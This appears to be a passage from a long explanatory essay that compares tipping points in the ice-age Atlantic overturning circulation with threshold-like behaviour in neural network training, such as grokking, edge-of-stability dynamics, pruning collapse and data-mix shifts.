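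Wang and Jacot's theorem covers only small learning rates, so it doesn't strictly rule out the escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner report. But some of those escapes occurred at a learning rate of 0.0005, and nobody has reconciled the two results. Ziyin and Ueda saw networks with two hidden layers escape the unlearned state after a long delay, but they had added random noise to the training, and that kind of noise doesn't fade as the weights shrink.

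### From a trapped network to grokking

Researchers first saw grokking when they trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on modular arithmetic. A typical task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. The network trains on half of the possible sums and soon memorises them. It groks much later, when its accuracy on the other half reaches nearly 100%.

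A linear network can't memorise a set of noisy examples in this way. To get a similar curve, Ersoy and Wiesner took a network that had lost the weaker feature and trained it on only 25 examples, with β at 0.0025. Its error levelled off on both the training examples and unseen ones, and was higher on the unseen ones. After about 1,500 epochs the network learned the missing feature and both errors fell sharply. They conclude that grokking doesn't require memorisation. But before the jump, the network's performance on its training examples was still well short of its best, whereas in ordinary grokking it is already close to perfect.

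It is also doubtful that noise caused this jump. The stated batch size was 64, but there were only 25 training examples. Unless the program could draw the same example more than once per batch, every batch contained the whole training set and there was no batch noise. A delay of this length can also occur without noise. In the one-feature model, if the weights for the missing feature start at 0.01 (an arbitrary but plausible value), ordinary gradient descent at the stated learning rate takes about 1,500 steps to learn the feature, without crossing a barrier.

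Another difference is that networks that grok normally start from random weights, whereas in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments a random start led to fast learning. For their account to explain ordinary grokking, something early in training has to trap the network. They suggest that a task with many features creates many metastable states, so a network might learn some features quickly and get stuck on others. They predict that it would then grok in stages, with longer delays in deeper networks. They also report that networks with nonlinear operations go through the same kind of transition, as Ziyin and Ueda had found earlier. But a transition at a critical β doesn't show that noise-driven escape causes the delay in grokking.

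### Delays without a barrier

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Their network therefore had neither the valley that weight decay creates nor the noise needed to escape from it. They explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. At first it can fit the training examples by recombining the features it started with, which takes only very small changes to its weights. Researchers call this lazy training. Later the weights move far enough to change the features themselves, and the network finds a solution that also works on new examples.

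In Kumar and colleagues' main task, the output depends on the square of one particular combination of D inputs. The number of examples needed to learn this is proportional to D² for a network with fixed features and to D for one that can change its features. With a number of examples between those two amounts, the network can fit its training examples early and generalise late. Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the lazy phase lasts longer. As they reduced the constant, the delay shrank continuously to nothing, and the same adjustment removed grokking from a one-layer transformer.

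*Position* (2025) goes further and attributes grokking to a badly chosen start, which one can avoid by using smaller initial weights or larger target values. It bases this on linear models closely related to Ersoy and Wiesner's. A deep linear network can therefore illustrate either explanation, so its grokking-like curve isn't evidence for one over the other.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) does give weight decay a central role, but its explanation involves no barrier. It distinguishes two kinds of circuit, or part of the network that carries out one method. A memorising circuit forms quickly, while a general circuit forms slowly but can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but a general rule needs the same weights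 however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorising takes smaller weights than the general rule.

From this they predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it continued training on too few examples, an effect nobody had reported. Their experiments confirmed this, and accuracy on unseen examples dropped sharply around a critical training-set size. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to where the drop occurred. This is hard to reconcile with Ersoy and Wiesner's model, in which that strength determines which states exist. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, which suggests a mixture of both circuits.

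The circuit account is the best supported of these explanations where weight decay is present, because it has made successful predictions of this kind. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, since grokking also happens without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that many studies find a correlation between grokking and the overall size of the weights, but that the causal relationship is unclear.

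Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked directly for a barrier between memorising and generalising. They trained one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic, then sampled a very large number of other weight settings to estimate how much of the space of possible weights corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. If there were a barrier, the networks in between would have a higher training loss or occupy much less of the space. Zhang and colleagues found neither in the two tasks that showed grokking.

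They compare grokking to the behaviour of glass. When a liquid cools quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then shift very slowly towards a more stable one. Training likewise reduces the loss so fast that the network ends up with a poor solution. The gradients are then tiny, so it improves very slowly. When they built a training method with more random motion, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay. Both their account and Ersoy and Wiesner's predict that more noise shortens the delay, so that result alone can't distinguish them.

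Their evidence against a barrier is also limited, because it reduces each network's hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers. This summary could hide a barrier on the path that training takes, because other networks with the same two numbers may lie on easier paths.

The same group later found that networks with perfect accuracy on unseen examples can be in different regimes. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared a conventionally trained network with one sampled from the largest region of good solutions. Both scored 100%. When each was then trained to memorise 500 random examples alongside the original ones, accuracy on the unseen part of the original task fell to about 75% in the conventional network and about 95% in the other. Counting a network's regimes therefore requires disturbing it as well as measuring its accuracy.

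### Looking for two regimes across sizes

Many papers call grokking a phase transition because the accuracy curve is steep. But a gradual change can also look steep in a single system, so physicists compare systems of different sizes and check whether the change gets sharper as the system grows. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) compared eight network sizes, but mainly on a task with only four examples. The experiment used the same four examples for training and testing, so it couldn't show test accuracy rising later than training accuracy.

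Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran a fuller test on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a chosen number. They treated that number, which ranged over primes from 53 to 397, as the size of the system. They also varied the fraction of all sums used for training and ran 50 networks with different random starts at each setting. They measured how strongly each network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, rather than its accuracy.

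As the primes grew, the change in this measure became sharper and stayed near a training fraction of about 0.4. The differences between runs also peaked there, and the peak kept growing with size, whereas a gradual change should make it level off. Bi and colleagues compared growth with levelling off using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for how well competing formulas fit, and growth scored better by 16.8 points, a large margin. However, they tested only one simple formula for levelling off. The measurements also describe networks at the end of training, so they are better evidence of whether a network learns the rule than of why it takes so long.

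A sharp transition can happen with or without two coexisting stable states. Water at its boiling point can be liquid or vapour under the same conditions, but in a continuous transition only one state is stable at a time. If networks trained on modular addition had two stable states near the critical training fraction, some of the 50 runs should end in each, giving two separate groups of results. Bi and colleagues found a single group at every setting they checked. Another of their statistics showed possible signs of coexistence for the two largest primes, and they leave the question open. For now, the clear evidence that a trained network can have two stable states under the same conditions comes from small linear networks with weight decay.

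## What set off the ice-age shifts

Stommel's equation explains how the circulation could have two regimes. An explanation of the ice-age record also needs a cause that pushed the ocean past a threshold about 25 times and brought it back each time. Some researchers have proposed meltwater, slow changes in ice sheets and carbon dioxide, or random weather. Others argue that the ocean, the sea ice and the air above them can switch back and forth without an outside trigger. Most of these accounts assume that the circulation itself changed, and the evidence for that is good but incomplete.

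### Evidence for a changing circulation

Like the Bermuda Rise core, the chemistry of deep water in the South Atlantic indicates that the flow was weaker in cold phases, and the magnetic properties of North Atlantic sediment indicate that it was strong in warm phases. Antarctica also warmed slowly while Greenland was cold, by about 1 °C in ordinary cold phases and by 2 to 3 °C in those with Heinrich events, when vast numbers of icebergs poured out of Hudson Strait. A weaker overturning circulation would cause this warming because it carries less heat out of the South Atlantic. *Planetary energy budget during abrupt glacial climate events*, by Buizert, Abe-Ouchi and colleagues, also reports that the abrupt changes coincided with switches in the circulation's strength.

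Li and Born (2019), in *Coupled atmosphere-ice-ocean dynamics in Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, call the evidence equivocal. The shortest events left no signal in the ocean sediments, either because the circulation didn't change or because the change was too brief for the sediment to record. Each core also samples only one place, and the overturning can become shallower, or its water can sink in a different area, without the circulation stopping. Li and Born therefore don't rule out that the circulation responded to the climate shifts instead of driving them.

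In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss whether the circulation has collapsed before and whether it could do so again. MacGilchrist and colleagues report that the participants broadly agreed that the evidence for a total collapse is weaker than researchers once thought, even for Heinrich Stadial 1 and the Younger Dryas, two cold periods near the end of the ice age that are often cited as examples. The participants also agreed that the strength and structure of the circulation almost certainly changed in those periods. Roquet and Wunsch (2022) had already complained in *The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation and its Hypothetical Collapse* that many arguments about collapse seem "far-more definitive than is warranted".

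A threshold could explain the shifts even if the circulation never collapsed completely, because this explanation requires only a strong regime and a clearly weaker one. But the size of the change in circulation matters when inferring the ocean's behaviour from Greenland's temperature.

### How sea ice enlarges the jump

Greenland was about 12 °C colder in cold phases than in warm ones, but the surface of the mid-latitude North Atlantic was only about 1.5 °C colder. Sea ice explains much of the difference. In winter, open water heats the much colder air above it. Ice blocks that heat and reflects sunlight. When the ice retreats, the air above the water therefore warms far more than the water does.

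Li and Born describe climate-model experiments in which shifting the edge of the winter sea ice changes Greenland's annual temperature by 8 to 16 °C, about as much as the ice cores show. Ice in the Nordic Seas, between Greenland and Norway, has the largest effect, and ice farther south adds little. The ice cores also contain evidence that the sea ice moved. The proportion of heavy hydrogen in the snow depends partly on where its moisture evaporated, and the moisture source shifted abruptly at the same times as the temperature.

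A moderate change in the circulation could cause a very large temperature jump in Greenland if it moved the ice edge across the Nordic Seas. The sea ice could also hide differences between cold phases. In Greenland, cold phases with Heinrich events look much like those without them, although conditions elsewhere were more extreme. Neither the size nor the speed of a Greenland warming reliably shows how the overturning circulation changed.

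### Meltwater and icebergs

Most models need extra fresh water to shut the circulation down, and melting ice sheets are the obvious source. Sediments from every cold phase contain grit that icebergs dropped as they melted, and the six Heinrich events of the last ice age left thick layers of it. Corals and Red Sea sediments suggest that a Heinrich event may have raised sea level by more than 15 metres. If a 15-metre rise took 500 years (the true duration is uncertain), fresh water entered the ocean at an average of about 0.34 Sv, which is above the freshwater threshold in several of the models described earlier.

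The timing fits less well with fresh water as the trigger, since according to Li and Born it seems to have arrived after the abrupt transitions. This order could arise because heat builds up beneath the sea ice during a cold phase, and the warmer water can melt the submerged edges of ice sheets and release icebergs. Icebergs also last longer in cold water, so more of them reach distant sites even if the ice sheets release no more than usual. The icebergs may therefore result from the cooling and then make it worse.

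Meltwater also explains only part of the cycle. It can weaken the circulation, but the abrupt recoveries need explaining too. In most state-of-the-art models, recovery after the added fresh water stops is smoother than in the Greenland record.

The case for meltwater is stronger at the end of the ice age, when the ice sheets were breaking up. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New climate model reveals the triggers of abrupt climatic changes* describes eight simulations of that period, which suggest that icebergs and rerouted rivers triggered the shifts. Li and Born leave these late swings out of their review because they may have had a different cause from the twenty or so earlier events.

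### Ice sheets and carbon dioxide

Dansgaard-Oeschger events were most common when ice sheets were of intermediate size and sea level was roughly 45 to 80 metres below today's. They were rare in warm periods and when the ice sheets were largest. This suggests that slow changes in the background climate moved the circulation into and out of a range where it could shift abruptly.

Li and Born discuss a simulation with the COSMOS climate model in which the ice sheet over North America gradually grew taller. The taller ice sheet pushed the winds north, which brought more salt and less Arctic fresh water into the Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland. Deep convection suddenly began there when the height of the ice sheet, which is the forcing in this account, crossed a threshold. The model had two stable regimes when the ice volume was between 0.25 and 0.45 of its ice-age maximum.

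More carbon dioxide can also restore a strong flow, partly by reducing sea ice. But the circulation also affects carbon dioxide. Its atmospheric concentration rose by up to about 20 parts per million during the cold phases with Heinrich events, probably because the weak circulation changed how much carbon the ocean stored. Carbon dioxide is therefore a forcing if the system is the ocean alone, but a slow variable if the system is the whole climate.

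Slow changes in ice sheets and carbon dioxide probably determined when abrupt shifts were possible, but they are less convincing as the trigger of each shift. Shifts recurred during some periods of several thousand years in which carbon dioxide varied by less than 10 parts per million. Ice sheets also change slowly, yet some warm phases lasted only a few centuries. Something faster probably determined when each shift happened.

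### Random pushes

Weather is one candidate for the faster cause. Some researchers saw a 1,470-year cycle in the events, which would suggest an external periodic cause. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) reports that others found this cycle hard to establish statistically and proposed random triggers instead.

Several climate models show that weather can start an abrupt shift. Li and Born describe a run of the EC-Earth model in which neither greenhouse gases nor any other forcing changed. It went as follows:

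1. An unusual pattern of high pressure cooled part of the North Atlantic.
2. Sea ice spread, which raised the air pressure further and favoured more ice.
3. Ice drifted past the southern tip of Greenland, and its meltwater weakened deep convection.
4. Surface water then stayed in the cold air for longer, so more of it froze.

The cold lasted over a century before the same process ran in reverse. A nearly identical cold spell in another model, CCSM4, lasted 200 years. Both runs used pre-industrial conditions, in which the real climate has no Dansgaard-Oeschger events. Li and Born conclude that current models contain the necessary physics but respond wrongly to background conditions.

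*A model for Dansgaard-Oeschger events and millennial-scale abrupt climate change* (2020) uses chaotic weather to drive sea ice that occasionally spreads to an extreme extent. These extremes disturb the slowly changing ocean much more than bell-curve noise would, and can push it abruptly from its cold state to a warmer one. The model contains no random numbers, because its weather follows fixed equations, but someone who modelled only the ocean would call the result a noise-induced shift. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* also notes that whether a shift counts as noise-induced depends partly on the modelling framework.

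A push could also come from outside the climate system. *Volcanic eruptions linked to abrupt climate changes during the last ice age*, from the Norwegian research centre NERSC, suggests that strong eruptions cooled the climate, weakened the overturning and helped set off warmings. Such a push would be brief, so it could start a lasting change only if the ocean was already susceptible.

Noise or eruptions could explain the irregular timing of the events, but not the gradual cooling in the ice cores. If the warm regime were simply stable, the temperature should fluctuate around a steady value until the next large disturbance. The cooling suggests that something was changing slowly during each warm phase.

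### An oscillation without outside forcing

Li and Born explore the idea that the events were a spontaneous oscillation of the ocean, sea ice and atmosphere. A simple version depends on heat stored beneath the ice:

1. In a cold phase, ice covers the Nordic Seas. A layer of cold, fresh water lies beneath it, with warmer, saltier Atlantic water below. The salt keeps the lower water denser, so the layers don't mix and little heat escapes.
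2. Atlantic water continues to flow in at depth. Its heat accumulates, and the lower water gradually becomes lighter.
3. Eventually the lower water is light enough for the layers to overturn. Heat reaches the surface and melts the ice.
4. The open water heats the air, and Greenland warms abruptly. As the surface water cools and sinks, the overturning strengthens and draws in more salty water.
5. The stored heat runs down and ice starts to grow again. Freezing seawater expels salt, which sinks and helps to restore the layers. The ice closes over the sea, and heat begins to build up once more.

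The slow variable is the heat stored beneath the fresh layer. It is part of the system, changes much more slowly than the ice, and determines whether the ice-covered regime is stable.

The equation for the ball in a landscape can describe such a cycle if φ, which represented an outside forcing before, now changes in response to x:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ

dφ/dt = −ε(x − c)

Here x is negative in the cold regime and positive in the warm one, and φ is the stored heat relative to a middle value. The small number ε makes φ change slowly, and c is the value of x at which heat gain and loss balance.

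With c = 0, the system jumps between cold and warm phases without any outside change. Stored heat, φ, rises throughout the cold phase until it reaches a threshold at about 0.385, where the cold valley disappears and x jumps to about 1.15. Heat then drains away, and x declines gradually to 0.58. At a second threshold, φ ≈ −0.385, the warm valley disappears and x drops to −1.15. When ε is small, each phase lasts roughly 0.8/ε, while the jumps between phases remain fast.

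The warm phase in this model has the sawtooth shape of the ice-core record. But warming and cooling are symmetric in the equations, whereas the real warmings were more abrupt than the coolings.

With c = −0.7, the system instead comes to rest in the cold regime. A sudden push that raises x by slightly more than 0.25 sets off a complete warm phase, after which the system returns to the cold regime and stays there until another push. Mathematicians call such a system excitable. *Influence of external forcings on abrupt millennial-scale climate changes* (2015) describes explanations of the ice-age events based on self-sustained oscillation and on excitability, and notes that the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, a well-known pair of equations, can produce either. The rival explanations may therefore be compatible. Ice sheets and carbon dioxide could determine whether the system oscillates, changes regime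 only when pushed, or stays where it is.

Some full climate models also oscillate. Under conditions from the coldest part of the ice age, a version of CESM cycled regularly without any change in forcing. According to Li and Born, each warming began when a large hole opened in the sea ice southeast of Greenland, and the transition took a single winter. The coolings were more gradual, as in the ice cores. However, the model's sea ice grew to tens of metres thick, and the real events were rare under such cold conditions.

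An oscillation that can occur without a changing force to drive it can still depend on the background climate. *Atmospheric CO2 control of spontaneous millennial-scale ice age climate oscillations* (Vettoretti, Ditlevsen and colleagues, 2022) examines how carbon dioxide affects such cycles. In simulations with another climate model, HadCM3, less carbon dioxide shortened the warm phases, while more carbon dioxide thinned the sea ice and suppressed the oscillation.

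What sets the length of the cycle is less clear. Ocean currents carry about 0.4 petawatts of heat into the Nordic Seas today. Li and Born report that extensive ice cover there could persist only with about 0.1 petawatts or less, and that a simple model of the water beneath the ice produced cycles lasting millennia only with about 0.005 petawatts. Local heat storage therefore probably isn't enough on its own, and the flow of heat from the south must change as well. Saha (2015), in *Millennial-scale stable oscillations between sea ice and convective deep water formation*, combined sea ice with a model of the ocean circulation and suggested that the extent of the ice and the speed of the flow could set a timescale of about 1,500 years. *A Simple Model for Global Temperature Control on Dansgaard–Oeschger Oscillations* also combines rapid changes in sea ice with a gradual recharge.

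Salt is another possible slow variable. When the North Atlantic is cold, the tropical rain belt moves south, which leaves the water north of the equator saltier. That salt can later reach the regions where water sinks and help restart the overturning.

I think an internal oscillation, with occasional pushes and a suitable background climate, explains the ice-age shifts better than meltwater alone. It accounts for the gradual cooling within each event, the recovery from each cold phase and the late arrival of icebergs. But most of the support comes from models, and no model has reproduced all the features of the events under realistic conditions.

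In the comparison with trained networks, the trigger could therefore be a slowly changing variable inside the network, if researchers can identify one, rather than an outside forcing.

### The speed of present-day warming

Today's climate does have a strong, rapidly changing outside forcing. The experts at the 2026 workshop agreed that human-caused warming will weaken the overturning circulation. They disagreed on whether realistic warming could tip it, meaning that amplifying feedbacks would then drive it to a much weaker or collapsed state. They thought the circulation could plausibly have more than one stable regime. MacGilchrist and colleagues recommend that modellers look for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide instead of adding fresh water.

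van Westen and colleagues did this in their rate experiment, which appeared in Nature Climate Change, although they also kept a fixed input of fresh water. As described earlier, the circulation survived 5.5 °C of slow warming but began to collapse near 2 °C when carbon dioxide rose faster. The slow run and the two faster ones all ended at about four times the pre-industrial concentration, after 1,750, 350 and 175 model years. The final concentration therefore can't explain the different outcomes.

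In the fast runs, the surface of the northern Atlantic became lighter much sooner than the water below, so surface water was no longer dense enough to supply the deep flow. Fresh water then accumulated in the upper kilometre, and the salt feedback completed the collapse. In the slow run, the deeper water had time to become lighter too. More evaporation made the Atlantic saltier, and less melting sea ice reached the sinking region. Around model year 800, the retreating ice allowed deep convection in the Labrador Sea, and the circulation strengthened by about 3 Sv.

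In the team's five-box model, whether the circulation collapses can depend on how fast the air warms. Warming the northern air by 5 °C lowers the threshold for collapse from 0.486 to 0.342 Sv of freshwater input. With the input fixed at 0.45 Sv, the circulation collapses however slowly the air warms. If the input instead falls by 0.04 Sv for every degree that the northern ocean warms, slow warming reduces it to about 0.32 Sv, just below the new threshold. In that case, the circulation survived when the air warmed by 0.01 °C a year but collapsed at 0.05 °C a year, because the threshold fell faster than the freshwater input. This collapse differs from the simplest rate-induced shift, in which the system never crosses a threshold.

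The first version of the study compared the slow run with standard emissions scenarios, which also differed in total forcing and in the mix of gases and particles. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected to this comparison and recommended a faster run to the same carbon dioxide concentration. The final paper includes two such runs, which make it much easier to isolate the effect of speed. Even two runs that differ only in speed can show that, in this model, the level of warming alone doesn't determine whether the circulation collapses. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the two fast runs began to collapse at almost the same warming, 2.02 and 1.99 °C.

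A few runs of one model place its critical rate between 0.5 and 2.5 parts per million a year for one starting state, but they can't establish a safe rate for the real ocean. Another reviewer pointed out that the large freshwater input made that state especially sensitive, and that models with different sea ice or convection might behave differently. The starting state does matter, since under a medium-emissions scenario the same model's circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv of added fresh water but recovered with 0.18 Sv.

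Van Westen and colleagues also suggest a critical warming rate of 0.29 °C per decade for the real world. They assume that a collapse begins at 2.5 °C in 2060, which leaves about 1 °C of further warming over 35 years. The figure is therefore the average pace of warming in that scenario, and no experiment has tested whether a slightly slower pace would be safe.

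## What could play the part of a slow forcing in an AI system

An obvious objection to using the ocean as a model is that a neural network has no equivalent of meltwater to push it slowly toward a threshold. The data and settings may stay the same throughout training, and an ordinary deployed network doesn't change at all.

Developers change several things during training, and some quantities inside the network drift on their own, but few of these act as a slow forcing the way meltwater does on the North Atlantic overturning circulation.

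### Three tests for a forcing

Fresh water has three properties that make Stommel's account work, and each gives a test for a candidate in an AI system:

1. Does it change slowly compared with the system's own response? If not, the system never stays close to a steady state, and the speed of the push may matter more than any threshold.
2. Does it come from outside? If the system's own behaviour drives it, it is a slow variable, and nobody can hold it back without interfering with the system.
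3. Can someone turn it back? If not, nobody can trace a hysteresis loop.

In climate models, fresh water passes all three tests because the researchers set it. In the real ocean, it may not, since ice-age icebergs may have partly resulted from the cooling and today's forcing may be too fast for the first test. A candidate that fails a test could still cause a shift, but probably not in the way Stommel's equation describes.

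| Candidate | Slow? | From outside? | Can someone turn it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Usually, after the first steps | Yes | Yes |
| Weight decay | Normally constant | Yes | Yes |
| Data mix | Usually changes in jumps | Yes | Yes, if the old data survive |
| Model size | No single network changes | Yes | No |
| Reward pressure | Varies | Partly | Partly |
| Share of weights pruned | Yes, with retraining between cuts | Yes | In principle |
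| Context length | Yes | Partly | Yes, by deleting text |
| Model outputs in later training data | Yes | Depends on where the system ends | Partly, by filtering |

### Learning rate, weight decay and data

Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes the schedule for OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented language model with seven billion weights. The warm-up took 2,000 steps, and the rate then fell smoothly towards a tenth of its peak over four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This decline is slow, external and reversible. The learning rate sets how far the network moves at each step, and therefore how steep-sided a valley it can stay in, but it doesn't reshape the loss landscape.

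The speed of the learning-rate warm-up also matters. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that a very short warm-up consistently produced spikes and plateaus in the loss, and that a higher peak learning rate needs a proportionally longer warm-up. Similarly, in the ocean runs, fast warming caused a collapse and slow warming didn't. However, an early plateau may only delay training, whereas a rate-induced shift leaves the system in a different regime.

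Researchers showed that weight decay can act as a threshold parameter by raising it step by step in the deep linear networks. Developers normally keep it constant, so in ordinary training it doesn't move the network towards a threshold.

The data mix is the closest counterpart to meltwater, because the loss is an average over the training examples, so changing the mix changes the loss landscape itself. Kalra and colleagues mixed OLMo-2 7B's original web text with mathematical text and measured how large a training step could be before the loss on various tasks began to rise. With mostly mathematical text, the limit for the original web text was about a tenth of the limit for the other tasks. The mix that allowed the largest step for all of them contained about 70% web text.

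They then trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixes of text and learning rates. Scores on school mathematics problems improved most when the steps exceeded the limit for the old text, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, held up best when the steps stayed within it. The best compromise had about 60% web text, close to the prediction.

Kalra and colleagues describe steps beyond the limit as leaving the "pre-trained basin". The limit marks where the old loss starts to rise, which isn't the same as the basin disappearing. They started each run from the same saved model and kept the mix fixed during the run. To look for hysteresis, someone would have to train a single network while slowly changing the mix in one direction and then back.

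### Model size and pruning

Model size doesn't work as a slow forcing, because developers normally train each size separately, from its own random starting weights. Some abilities appear in large language models and not in small ones, but a graph of ability against size compares different systems, like a graph of ocean circulation on planets of different sizes. It can bend sharply without any network having crossed a threshold. Recovery and hysteresis don't apply either, because the large network was never a small one.

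A developer can, however, enlarge a network while training it. *Taming Curvature* (2026) proposes gradually increasing a transformer's effective depth without changing its outputs at the moment of each increase. Depth could then be a forcing in the proper sense, though the method is meant to make training more stable.

Pruning shrinks a single network. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, trained two small networks to recognise handwritten characters. They removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps and retrained after each one. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of accuracy. In a four-layer network that read digits, accuracy collapsed when fewer than 1% of the connections remained. With Japanese characters, which are harder to recognise, accuracy began to decline earlier and collapsed when about 1.2% remained.

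The cuts pass the first two tests for a good forcing, since they were small and came from outside. But Pesce and colleagues interpret the collapse as a continuous transition, in which accuracy falls as a power of the distance from a critical density of connections. If they are right, the collapse differs from Stommel's threshold, where two stable regimes coexist. The evidence comes from two small networks, and in one of the four combinations of network and data, the results were too noisy to estimate the exponent reliably.

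They also removed connections without putting any back. They think retraining could in principle restore a collapsed network, because its outputs still carried some information about the input. *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning* (2023) describes sharp transitions that depend on both the density of the pruned network and the amount of noise in its original training.

### Reward pressure and recycled text

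In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the grader, but the pressure on a behaviour also depends on how often the model produces it. Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability p, and the behaviour scores Δ more than the alternative. Let z be the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The average score then rises with z at the rate Δp(1 − p), and training moves z in proportion:

dz/dt = Δp(1 − p)

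When p is tiny, the model almost never shows the behaviour, so training has little to reinforce. With time in units of 1/Δ, p takes about 905 units to rise from 0.1% to 1%, then 95 to reach 10%, and only 13 more to reach 50%. The behaviour seems to appear suddenly, although the grader never changed. A jump during reinforcement learning therefore doesn't imply that the reward crossed a threshold. In this simple case, the only stable outcome is that the model always shows the higher-scoring behaviour.

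Model-written text can also build up slowly in the training data of later models. This text is an external input to any one network, but it is part of the system if the system is a whole succession of models, as carbon dioxide was part of the ice-age climate system. Developers can partly reverse the build-up by filtering out model-written text or returning to older collections. If they train each model from scratch, only the stock of text persists from one model to the next, so any threshold would be a property of the succession rather than of a single network.

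### Slow variables inside training

The ice-age ocean may have shifted without any change in outside forcing, because heat built up slowly beneath the sea ice until the cold regime became unstable. Training also has slowly changing variables that could play the same part.

One candidate is the overall size of the weights. With η as the learning rate again and c as the strength of weight decay, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a fraction ηc at each step. If η is 0.001 and c is 0.1, the weight takes about 7,000 steps to halve. A network can fit its examples in far fewer steps, so weight decay can keep changing the network long after the training loss has levelled off. The circuit explanation of grokking depends on this slow drift, but it doesn't require any regime to lose stability.

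Researchers know more about **sharpness**, the largest curvature of the training loss at the network's current weights. To see why it matters, consider a valley with the simplest possible shape, a loss of ½ax², where a is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is ax, so a training step changes x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The distance shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the network overshoots the bottom but ends up slightly closer to it. At 210, the factor is −1.1, so after 50 steps the swings are more than 100 times as large. In a valley with many dimensions, the same calculation applies along each main direction of curvature, so the direction with the highest curvature determines whether the steps are stable.

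Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness tends to rise throughout training. They used the full training set at every step, so there was no batch noise. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. With ordinary steps, it rose only to 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. They called this regime the edge of stability.

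Sharpness doesn't always rise. Cohen and colleagues saw a smaller rise in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that sharpness rises only if it would settle at a higher level than where it started.

### Why crossing the limit doesn't lead to a new regime

Sharpness looks like a match for the slow variable in the ocean account. It is a property of the system, it usually drifts slowly compared with the movement across the valley, and the smooth descent becomes unstable when it reaches a known value. In one of the 2021 experiments, with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights began to swing back and forth when sharpness passed 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then started falling again.

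A small extension of the quadratic model shows how this can happen. Let the curvature S be something that training can change, and let the loss be

½Sx² − kS

The term −kS represents the tendency towards greater sharpness. A training step now changes both variables:

x becomes (1 − ηS)x

S becomes S + η(k − ½x²)

While x is small, S rises steadily. Once S passes 2/η, the swings in x grow. When x² exceeds 2k, the swings push S back down, and they shrink once S falls below 2/η.

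Real networks do something similar. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains the mechanism, and *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows it step by step. The usual quadratic approximation of the loss treats curvature as constant. Including the next term shows that oscillation along the sharpest direction moves the weights towards regions where the loss is less sharp in that direction, so training repeatedly leaves the stable region and returns to it. The salt feedback in Stommel's model instead amplifies a disturbance.

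Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, explains why training reaches the limit in the first place. If d is the change in the weights at one step and r the average curvature along it, then, added up over all steps,

Σ |d|²(2/η − r) = 2 × (initial loss − final loss)

The right-hand side is limited because the loss can't fall forever. If the sum of the squared steps on the left grows without limit while the loss stays bounded, the average curvature along those steps must approach 2/η. But if the steps shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite, the curvature need not approach that value.

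Litman also shows that in a two-layer linear network, a steady oscillation appears as the learning rate passes the critical value. Its size grows from zero as the square root of the excess. Stommel's threshold also has a square-root rule, but there two states merge and the system has to jump. Here the change is gradual, and lowering the learning rate should shrink the oscillation to zero at the same critical value, without hysteresis.

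A learning rate far above the limit can have a more lasting effect. Kalra and colleagues describe how training can "catapult" out of a valley and settle in a flatter one. In the landscape picture, this is closer to a regime shift, and lowering the learning rate wouldn't by itself return the network to the old valley.

### Sharpness in language models

Most language models train with Adam, a method that rescales the step for each weight and averages recent gradients. For Adam, Kalra and colleagues give the limit as

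(2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β)

where β controls the averaging, γ is the strength of weight decay, and the curvature is rescaled to match Adam's steps. With η = 0.01, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the limit is about 3,800, and weight decay lowers it by only about 2.

Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation in large models. Kalra and colleagues instead tried larger and larger steps in the direction of the next update until the loss rose, which gives a related measure. In OLMo-2 7B, this measure fell early in training and then increased for the rest of it, as one would expect if the declining learning rate was raising the limit on sharpness. An increase alone doesn't prove that the model was at the limit.

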